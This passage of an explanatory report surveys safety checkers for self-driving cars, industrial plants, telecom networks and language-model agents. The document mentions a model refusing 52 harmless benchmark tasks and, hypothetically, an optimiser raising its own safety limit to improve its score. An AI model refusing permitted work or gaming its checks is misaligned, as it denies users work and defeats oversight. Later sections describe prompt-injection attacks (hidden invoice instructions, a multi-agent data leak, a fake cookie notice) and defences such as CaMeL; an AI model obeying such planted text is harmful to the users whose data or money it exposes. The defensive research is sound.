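A warning also works only if the driver expects to need it. NHTSA asked Tesla about a post in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In June, while the investigation was open, Elluswamy showed a car driving in dense fog and told his audience this was no problem.

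The investigation has no published result yet. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December, according to an AI-generated article published that day by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months and then either closes the case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

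### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million vehicles. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports that the count later rose to at least 80.

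Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but Electrek reports that repeated extensions moved the deadline for crash data, including video, to 9 March. NHTSA granted another partial extension on 20 March and doesn't appear to have published a finding since.

Regulators are also examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). If they do, a separate check could probably prevent it, since the car measures its own speed and a map can store the limit and the hours when it applies.

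### Would a second stack have prevented these crashes?

In glare or fog, whether a second stack would help depends mostly on its sensors. If it used the same cameras as the first, it could miss the same vehicle. It could still slow the car when the picture was poor, but only if it recognised the problem, which Tesla's detector often failed to do.

Radar might have detected some of the vehicles through fog or dust. NHTSA is asking about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras. But the document's contents aren't public, and radar has weaknesses too. Musk has defended removing radar by arguing that conflicting sensors confuse the system.

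The nine crashes alone also aren't enough to estimate how much a different design would have helped. An engineer would need to know how far Teslas drove in glare, fog and dust, and how often similar cars with radar crashed in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help estimate the overall crash rate but not the share of driving in fog.

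The red-light cases seem to involve at least two faults. Some owners complained that their car didn't detect or display the signal correctly. A rule against entering a junction on red would not have helped if it relied on the same wrong reading. In other cases, the car apparently stopped at the light and then set off while it was still red. If the car had read the signal correctly, the rule might have kept it there. NHTSA hasn't published how many cases involve each fault. Waymo's record is also a reason for caution about relying on such a rule, because its validation layer covers traffic law and its cars still passed stopped school buses.

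The absence of a second stack doesn't make Tesla's overall safety record bad. Elluswamy says that over more than 10 billion miles, driving with FSD has been twice as safe as driving manually with active safety. But the FSD figure leaves out crashes that the supervising driver prevented, and drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so the comparison is weak evidence about how safely the network would drive alone.

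### Two stacks in one Mercedes

Nvidia describes the CLA's software, DRIVE AV, as an end-to-end stack that does the core driving and a parallel "classical" stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. The classical stack separates perception from planning, but it may still use machine learning, since Nebot and Berrio Perez note that each module in such a stack may use some. If Nvidia trained both stacks on the same kinds of scenes, they could fail in the same situations.

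Nvidia's newest driving model, Alpamayo, is an end-to-end model. It is a vision-language-action model, so it takes in video, reasons in words and produces a driving action. Nvidia released a 10-billion-parameter version to researchers in January 2026. When the car meets something unfamiliar, the model is supposed to break the situation into steps, consider several actions and choose the safest. Nvidia's wider safety programme, Halos, pairs Alpamayo with what Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls independent safety checks.

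The CLA has no lidar, and both stacks run on a single Orin chip, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). If that chip fails, both stacks presumably fail with it, and the driver has to take over. Tesla runs copies of the same networks on two chips, which protects better against a chip failure, while the CLA's two different kinds of software protect better against a mistake that only one kind would make.

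The protection Nvidia's two stacks provide depends on which sensors feed each one. Nvidia says the car's design includes "sensor diversity" and that the stacks provide redundancy in sensing as well as planning. But it doesn't say which sensors they share or how often both stacks fail at once.

### Choosing between two paths

A car with two stacks needs a way to decide which one to follow. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the system. Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software, says in RoboHorizon's report that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end network's.

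"Safest and most comfortable" could describe two different procedures. Suppose the end-to-end network proposes passing a cyclist smoothly at 0.9 metres, and the classical stack proposes braking hard and passing at 1.5 metres. An evaluator that required a gap of at least 1 metre would reject the smooth path and take the other. An evaluator that combined safety and comfort in a single score might choose the smooth path, because its comfort could outweigh the smaller gap. Only the first procedure is a checker in the usual sense. Nvidia hasn't explained which one it uses, or what the car does if neither path is safe.

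The evaluator can make the car less safe by rejecting a good path from the better stack, as well as by accepting a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the end-to-end network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 decisions and the classical stack once in 1,000. When only one path is dangerous, the evaluator picks it once in 100 times. If all the errors are independent, the car follows a dangerous path about once in 90,000 decisions, about one-ninth as often as with the end-to-end network alone.

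Now suppose the classical stack is much worse and proposes a dangerous path once in 50 decisions. The car then follows a dangerous path about once in 4,900 decisions, twice as often as without the second stack. In nearly all of these cases, the evaluator chooses a dangerous classical path over a safe one from the network.

Mobileye's design reduces this problem, because the Fallback's mistakes matter only after the Guardian has rejected the Primary's path. Nvidia may do something similar, which would also explain why the car usually follows the network. A developer whose system instead chooses between two planners on equal terms has to show that the weaker one drives well enough to be chosen.

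### Certificates and crash tests

On its product page, Nvidia calls the classical stack a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" but doesn't name the certificate or the standard. Nvidia does report that its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D and that TÜV SÜD certified its cybersecurity process. TÜV Rheinland, a separate certification company, assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.

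These foundations are especially useful when two stacks share a chip, because a sound operating system can keep them from interfering with each other. But its soundness isn't evidence that the classical stack will detect a pedestrian or that the evaluator will choose the right path. A safety case for the two-stack design would need separate evidence for both.

The CLA also earned the highest overall score of the 49 models Euro NCAP tested in 2025. Nvidia's software contributed to this result, which Nvidia presents as support for its approach. Although the score is good evidence about the car, it provides almost no evidence about the architecture. It combines four categories, including how well the car protects people in a crash. The parts most relevant to driving software cover functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance, and a car can do very well in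 them without an end-to-end network. Euro NCAP also didn't compare the CLA with the same car running only one stack.

Strong evidence will matter more when no driver supervises the car. eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia plan to use two parallel stacks in a Level 4 S-Class. The software company Spyrosoft describes Nvidia's Level 4 hardware as having lidar and two chips, each more powerful than the CLA's. These changes would address the CLA's two clearest common-cause risks, its single chip and its lack of lidar.

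### Are Waymo and Tesla converging?

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies exaggerate their differences. Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all train their driving networks end to end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in the article that "end to end" describes how a network is trained and doesn't rule out modules. Waymo's network has three large parts, but they are trained together. The article suggests that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's network would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Wayve's diagrams also include a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little.

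The remaining differences affect how well engineers can check each system. Waymo's engineers can test whether the encoder identified every object in a scene before the decoder used that information to plan. Tesla's engineers can also get a list of objects from their network, but the list is a side output, so a correct list doesn't prove that the network used it to plan a turn. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that a single undivided network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Tesla's driverless taxis in three cities are evidence against the strongest reading of that claim, but they don't establish how safe such a network is at scale.

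The convergence is also limited to the driver model. Waymo follows its network with a validation layer and uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. Nvidia adds a classical stack. A developer can accept all of Elluswamy's case for training one network and still put a separate checker after it. The CLA would be a good car for measuring what a checker adds, because engineers could replay recorded trips with and without its classical stack.

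## Industrial plants: safety shutdown systems beneath an AI optimiser

Before a chemical plant or refinery starts up, engineers have to estimate how often each automatic shutdown function will fail when it is needed. Waymo and Nvidia give no such figure for the checkers in their cars.

Industrial plants divide their automation into two systems. The basic process control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to meet production targets. The safety instrumented system shuts down part of the process if a measurement passes a fixed limit, and otherwise does nothing. It is both the checker and the fallback. Unlike the checkers in cars, it measures only the state of the process, not the control system's commands, so it works the same way whether a simple controller, a neural network or an operator caused the problem.

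The main standard is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), a reprint of the standard's 2003 guidelines, gives a typical shutdown function: close a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Engineers set the limit outside the normal operating range but far enough below the dangerous pressure to leave time for the valve to close. The margin does the same job as the edge of the recovery region in Simplex. (IEC (2026), the body that publishes the standard, now sells a 2016 edition.)

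### Separate sensors, logic and valves

Engineers generally give the two systems separate sensors, decision logic, valves and wiring. The guidelines illustrate the need for separate sensors with the example of a tank whose control system and shutdown system read the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system opens the inlet valve to refill the tank. The tank overfills, but the shutdown system doesn't act because its only reading is still low. The same fault causes the danger and disables the protection against it, as probably happened in the Cruise crash.

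A shared valve creates a similar problem, because a valve that jams open may be the reason the plant needs to shut down. If the control and shutdown systems share one anyway, the shutdown system has to override the control system. It usually does this by cutting power at the valve itself, downstream of any command from the control system, so the hardware enforces a no-bypass rule.

The guidelines still allow the shutdown system's sensors to send readings to the control system through isolators, which keep electrical faults in the control system from reaching the shutdown system. The control system can then compare these readings with its own to detect a faulty sensor.

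Common-cause failures also limit how much a second copy of the same equipment can reduce risk. The guidelines describe a shutdown system that cuts the risk by a factor of 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems would give more than 10 million, but the guidelines reject this calculation because both copies may follow the same mistaken specification, clog with the same material or freeze on the same night. They prefer adding a simple relay circuit built from different parts, even though it cuts the risk by a factor of only 130 on its own.

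The requirements, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also call for a manual shutdown control that doesn't depend on the safety system's logic. After a shutdown, the process has to stay in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise. Engineers have to specify any way of bypassing a shutdown function and how staff will end the bypass, which addresses the kind of decision that left Volvo's emergency brake off in Tempe.

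### A probability of failure for each function

IEC 61511 assigns each shutdown function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
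| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Much of this probability comes from faults that nobody has noticed. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it seizes, nobody will know until someone tests it or the plant needs it to close. Suppose a valve seizes once a century on average and staff test it once a year. It will have been stuck for an average of six months when a test reveals the fault. The plant is therefore unprotected for about half a year in every hundred, which gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.5 per cent and meets SIL 2. If staff test the valve only every three years, the probability rises to 1.5 per cent, which is SIL 1.

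The standard also limits how much engineers may rely on the control system. Unless they build it to the requirements for safety equipment, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they count one of its functions as protection, they may claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10. Under these rules, engineers could rely no more on a learned optimiser with an excellent record than on an ordinary controller.

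### When an optimiser uses up the margin

The accident rate depends on how often the plant needs the shutdown function and how often the function fails. If the plant needs it once in ten years and it fails 0.5 per cent of the time, the plant will fail to shut down once in 2,000 years on average.

Now suppose an optimiser takes over setting the plant's targets. The vessel used to run at 85 bar, and a surge of 15 bar, enough to reach the 100-bar limit, came once every ten years. The optimiser raises the pressure to 90 bar because the process yields more there. A surge of only 10 bar now reaches the limit, and surges of that size come once a year. The plant can therefore expect one failure to shut down every 200 years, ten times the previous rate.

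The safety system has not changed, and an inspector who tested the valve would find the same 0.5 per cent failure rate. The optimiser might never have broken a rule, since 90 bar is below the limit. The owner sees the extra yield every day, but the extra risk is hard to notice because the shutdown function works 199 times out of 200.

In the simulated driving tests by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor caught a smaller share of the dangers after the controller had more training. Here the share caught stays the same, but the number of dangers grows. Both problems could occur in one plant, for instance if an optimiser also made pressure rise faster than the valve could close. The Simplex proof rules out both in theory, but a real valve sometimes sticks, so relying on it more often increases the risk.

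To get back to one failure in 2,000 years with a demand every year, the function would have to fail on only 0.05 per cent of demands, which is SIL 3. Staff would have to test the same valve about every five weeks instead of once a year, and the standard might also require a second valve.

Multiplying the two figures stops working if demands become much more frequent. With one demand a week, it would predict an accident about every four years. But the valve seizes only once a century, and if staff repair it after each accident, one seizure can cause only one accident. Their rate therefore can't exceed one in 100 years. Under the standard, engineers therefore normally use the function's failure rate directly when demands come more than once a year. The yearly example is at the edge of the range where multiplication gives a reasonable answer.

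IEC 61511 treats the demand rate as an assumption in the safety argument. Engineers have to record it in the specification. Under the guidelines, they should also review it periodically and consider a higher SIL if the rate is higher than assumed. The guidelines add that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase demand. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise expects designers to consider how failures of ordinary controls could raise the demand on safety equipment. Retraining an optimiser or giving it a new target is arguably a control-system change that can increase demand, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

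Demands are much easier to count than accidents. If demands still occurred at the old rate of one in ten years, the chance of two or more shutdowns in two years would be less than 2 per cent. Two shutdowns in that time would therefore be a strong reason to investigate, long before anyone could observe a change in a rate of one accident in 200 years. Developers of other AI systems could likewise track how often their checker intervenes and treat a rise as a warning, even if the checker stops every bad action.

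### Learned control in data centres and chemical plants

Google's data centres are an early example of a learned optimiser under local checks. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool the servers with less energy. The operators found its advice useful but laborious to carry out, so the company let a new version control the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

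Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the most efficient of those that met constraints written by the operators. Before carrying out an action, the local control system in the data centre checked the action against its own constraints. If the AI still broke a constraint, or an operator switched it off, control passed smoothly to conventional rules. This fallback had to keep the cooling running because the servers would continue to produce heat.

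Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data. They add that the company had deliberately kept the AI within narrow operating limits and planned to widen them later to save more energy. In a chemical plant, widening the limits would mean reassessing the demand rate, because the optimiser would be using margin that had previously absorbed disturbances.

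The local check examined commands, so it resembles the checker in a car more than a safety instrumented system. Gamble and Gao don't say whether it had its own sensors, how often it rejected an action or how likely it was to miss a bad one. The energy savings are therefore good evidence for the optimiser but show little about the check.

Learned control has since reached chemical production. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials would formally adopt its reinforcement-learning software. The software had already controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that it had to balance keeping the liquid level stable, recovering waste heat and maintaining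 product quality, while using less steam. The team trained it on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers examined its control actions before it took over in stages. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the software is now a routine part of the plant's operations.

Training an optimiser on a simulator avoids experiments on a live column, but the simulator's accuracy depends on the data used to build it. If the plant has rarely run close to its limits, the data will contain few examples of those conditions, and the optimiser may find its savings there. Comparing shutdown demands before and after the optimiser's introduction would help to show whether the savings had made the plant less safe.

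### Language models and safety decisions

In December 2025, government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and it can invent plausible but false information.

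The guidance allows for machine-learning models near the equipment, where they detect faults, predict maintenance needs or help a local controller stay in a known safe state. It places language models mostly on business networks, where they might work with data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend that the plant push this data out so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network. They also want plants to define thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to limit AI's active control unless a human is involved.

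An operator who approves an optimiser's changes can add useful protection but can't replace the shutdown valve in the earlier example, which fails one time in 200. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, and it accepts a figure no better than one in a hundred even with exceptional care in design and training. CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it, which would raise the operator's failure rate over time.

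Language models can affect safety even when they are kept out of safety decisions. Suppose a manager gets advice from a model on the business network that the vessel can run at 90 bar, and an operator enters the new target. The model has made no safety decision and has no connection to any valve, but the plant will now need its shutdown function ten times as often. CISA recognises that false information can lead people to create unsafe conditions. The remedy here is to review the new target as a change to the plant, whoever or whatever suggested it.

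The guidance is voluntary, and formal standards are still being updated. IEC's draft third edition of IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511, clarifies how its scope applies to AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Triton: reaching the safety system through the network

In 2017, intruders entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the controllers of its safety instrumented system. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that could change the controllers' programs. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, and the investigation that followed found the intrusion. Nobody was hurt, but the intruders could have disabled the plant's protection against explosions and toxic leaks.

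The plant had dedicated safety controllers, as the standard recommends, but a computer that could program them was reachable over the network, so the systems were not fully separate. IEC 61511 partly addresses this problem. It counts an ordinary function and a safety function as adequately independent only if neither a failure of the ordinary function nor access to its programming can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. A drawing that shows two sets of sensors and valves doesn't establish this independence, because it may omit the computers that staff use to maintain them.

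An attack also invalidates the 0.5 per cent probability of failure on demand, which assumes that the valve seizes at times unrelated to pressure surges. An intruder can disable the valve and then raise the pressure, so that the shutdown fails every time. The draft of IEC 61508 leaves most requirements on malicious action to separate security standards, so a plant can have a good SIL rating and still be easy to attack.

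The same reasoning applies to an optimiser that can reach the safety controllers. It could do harm without hostile intent. If shutdowns counted against its production target and it could edit the 100-bar limit, raising the limit would improve its score. CISA's advice to push data out of the plant helps against both risks, as long as the connection carries nothing back in.

### Telecom networks without a common checker

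Telecom operators are also giving AI control of their equipment, but they have no equivalent of the plant's shutdown system beneath it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews research on mobile networks where several AI controllers work at once. One may save energy while another adds capacity and a third protects call quality. Belter and Głąbowski find no unified way to ensure that decisions by different controllers remain safe together as the network changes.

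Controllers can conflict even when each makes a reasonable decision with the information it has. In an illustrative scenario from Belter and Głąbowski, an energy controller switches off a radio carrier, one of the frequency channels a base station uses, because traffic is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three carriers can each handle 100 megabits per second and that traffic is at 150. Switching one off leaves 200, which is enough. Meanwhile, a capacity controller forecasts traffic of 260 and accepts it because its calculation includes all three carriers. The network is then 60 megabits per second short.

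A check at the moment of each decision wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the energy controller's plan was acceptable at first and became unacceptable a little later. Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose a layer that stores the assumptions behind each decision, such as low traffic and no other claim on the carrier, and tests them again before the network acts. If an assumption no longer holds, the layer can change, delay or reject the action. In the scenario, it lowers the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off.

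The layer could record the conditions in which the controller made its decision, add limits set by the operator, and check whether all of them still hold, without having to extract these assumptions from a neural network. Belter and Głąbowski acknowledge that such a list may be incomplete. The check also has to fit into the time the controller has to act, which for some of these controllers is 10 milliseconds to a second.

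O-RAN is an open design for mobile networks that lets operators install control applications from different developers. Its rules can already suppress a conflicting action, or reverse it after performance has dropped. Reversing a change may be good enough when the harm is a few slow downloads, but less so when callers can't reach an ambulance.

A plant's shutdown system is easier to specify because a pressure limit overrides every production target. A telecom network has fewer such limits. Belter and Głąbowski rank service continuity above energy savings in their scenario, but leave open how the layer should choose between two controllers with equally important aims.

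## Software agents: fixed rules between a language model and its tools

A telecom controller adjusts a small set of known settings, whereas a language-model agent may have access to email, files, a web browser and a bank account, and chooses which to use as it goes. The model proposes a tool call, such as reading a file or sending a payment. Ordinary software carries out the call, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. The natural place for a checker is between the model's proposal and the tool.

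*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting Simplex to language-model agents as an open question. The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | Self-driving car | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Driver model | Network that proposes a path | Language model that proposes tool calls |
| Checker | Software that tests the path | Gate that tests each call against rules |
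| Fallback | Braking or pulling over | Stopping, asking a person or undoing a step |
| Information | Sensor data | Documents, web pages and messages |

As the last row shows, a document can give an agent a new goal, whereas fog can hide a pedestrian from a car but can't give the car a new destination. This important difference arises because a language model receives both its instructions and its information as text.

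### A hostile invoice

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to pay a €1,200 invoice from a regular supplier. Before the invoice arrived, a criminal replaced the supplier's account number with their own and added an instruction in white text for AI assistants to email the customer list to an outside address.

The hidden line is a prompt injection, text that the agent should only read but may follow as an instruction. It is meant to add an action that the user never requested. A checker has to deal with this and with the false account number, which adds no action but corrupts a payment that the user did request.

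### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software (*CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026).

The "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the payment. The "quarantined" model reads the invoice and extracts the two values, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, so it can distort the extracted values but can't add a step that sends an email, because the program is already written.

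To protect the values, the interpreter tags each one with its source and the people who may read it, and copies the tags to anything the program computes from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against a policy, and allows or refuses the call. A policy for payments might require that the account number come from the user or another trusted source. The criminal's number came from the file, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

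A policy that considers only the source of an account number would also refuse the genuine invoice, because that number comes from a file too. It can't tell a genuine account number from a fraudulent one, just as a lidar can't tell a rock from a paper bag of the same shape, so it has to block both or allow both. The company can give the policy more information by having the plan look up the supplier's account in the company's own records. The plan then needs only the amount from the invoice, which the user can confirm.

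### The price in unfinished tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack. SecureClaw, a competing design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

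Much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks comes from its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It completed 67 per cent of them with the policies off and 37.5 per cent with them on. With the policies on, it blocked the attack in every run that finished. But in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack required a step that the plan would never contain, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it, and only the remaining third really tested the policies.

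CaMeL also costs more to run because the model processes more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the older GPT-4o model on AgentDojo, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent for the median task.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that recovers most of the lost tasks. Its plan can "endorse" a value, marking it as trusted even though it came from an untrusted source. The model must make these endorsements while it writes the plan, before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

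Both successful attacks were versions of the hostile invoice. The user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer do the genuine task. According to Garby and colleagues, several independent defences fail on the same kind of case, which suggests a limit to what any rule about the origin of data can do.

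### Secure agents that fail together

Companies often use several agents, one of which delegates tasks to the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that such a group can be insecure even when CaMeL protects every member. In the paper's demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

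The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how many harmless tasks three models completed in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
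| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |

The Fable 5 figures cover only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even though they were harmless. Newer models lose less performance, probably because they are better at planning for results they haven't seen yet. But on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL still reduced Fable 5's success rate from 88 to 68 per cent.

Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this benchmark can't measure what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies on data, so their results cover the hidden line in the invoice but not the false account number. Adding the policies would probably reduce task success further.

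### AgentSpec: rules in front of each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) adds written rules to an agent without changing the agent itself, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around a plan. It defines a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's banking example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. Reconsidering is the weakest response because it returns the decision to the component that the rule is supposed to check.

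A similar rule for the invoice could require the user's approval for any payment to an account that isn't on the company's list of suppliers. It would catch the criminal's account number and let a genuine payment through without delay. But with AgentSpec the model reads the hidden line directly and may propose emailing the customer list, which a payment rule doesn't cover. The company would need another rule for email, because AgentSpec stops only actions that its rules forbid. CaMeL stops unplanned actions without needing a rule for each one.

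Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a programming agent 750 risky requests, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 lacked the flaw that the request asked for, and excluding those, the rules caught about 91 per cent. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they judged them harmless.

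In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the programming agent's average run of 25 seconds.

The driving test used Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in eight scenarios where it had broken traffic laws or got stuck. With the rules, Apollo complied in every run. One rule changes the distances the planner keeps when following, yielding or overtaking if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. This rule depends on the planner using the new settings, so it is weaker than a checker that can reject a path. The 10-metre threshold is also the same at every speed, so at 50 km/h the rule would trigger too late for the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle.

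Writing rules takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs but prevented only five of the eight driving violations. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. One banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres.

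### Harm spread over permitted steps

Suppose a rule requires approval for any payment above €1,000. An agent could send €9,000 without approval by splitting it into ten payments of €900. The rule needs a running total to catch this. A daily total would catch ten payments made in one afternoon, but would miss payments made once a day for ten days.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defences for agents, including AgentSpec, apply rules to individual calls. Developers can write code that makes such a rule check earlier calls, but they have to do so for each case. Several designs from 2026 have rule languages with built-in support for referring to earlier calls. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and the checker allows a call only if that call and the ones before it could form the start of a permitted sequence. *Soteria*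 (2026) gives the example of an agent that may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. Similarly, a company could allow payment of the invoice only after the agent has matched it to an order.

Some violations are missing steps. If an agent must close every security ticket it opens but leaves one open, there is no tool call to refuse. CaMeLoT, software by Nikolaou and colleagues, therefore checks CaMeL's whole plan before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and branches, then searches every path for a violation. If it finds one, it sends the model a description of the faulty path, and the model revises the plan.

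The team wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that disconnected a computer without human approval and one that left a ticket open. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. A gap was expected because the team had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT can't check conditions that depend on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL handles those.

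All of these systems need someone to identify the dangerous sequence beforehand. They also need a record of every relevant call, which is hard to assemble if the payments come from several agents with separate logs.

### Tool calls have no stopping distance

The Simplex proof depends on equations that predict where a command will leave the car. No comparable equation predicts what follows from an email to a supplier, so a checker for an agent can't compute a general recovery region.

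Contracts for individual tools are a partial substitute. *Soteria* gives each tool a contract with two conditions, one on its inputs and one relating its inputs to its results. A payment contract could require that the account match the supplier's records and that the balance fall by exactly the amount paid, but it would not establish whether the company owed the money. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI-proposed changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is right is still probabilistic.

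The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The same mouse click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57 per cent of leading models' performance on a benchmark of desktop tasks.

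Foerster and colleagues left out the policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning. They then showed how an attacker could exploit this omission. A typical plan includes a step that closes any cookie notice. If an attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent follows its plan exactly, clicks the notice, and lands on the attacker's site.

### Stopping, asking and undoing

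An agent has an easier fallback than a car in one respect. Most invoices can wait until tomorrow, so the agent can just stop. But like a car, it has to stop at a safe point. If it stops after cancelling one supplier's contract and before signing the next, the company is left without supplies.

Asking a person works only if the questions are rare enough to get attention. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a rule flags every fraudulent payment and 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. The user gets about 21 questions for every 1,000 payments, and 20 of them concern legitimate payments. People who nearly always answer yes are likely to stop checking, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

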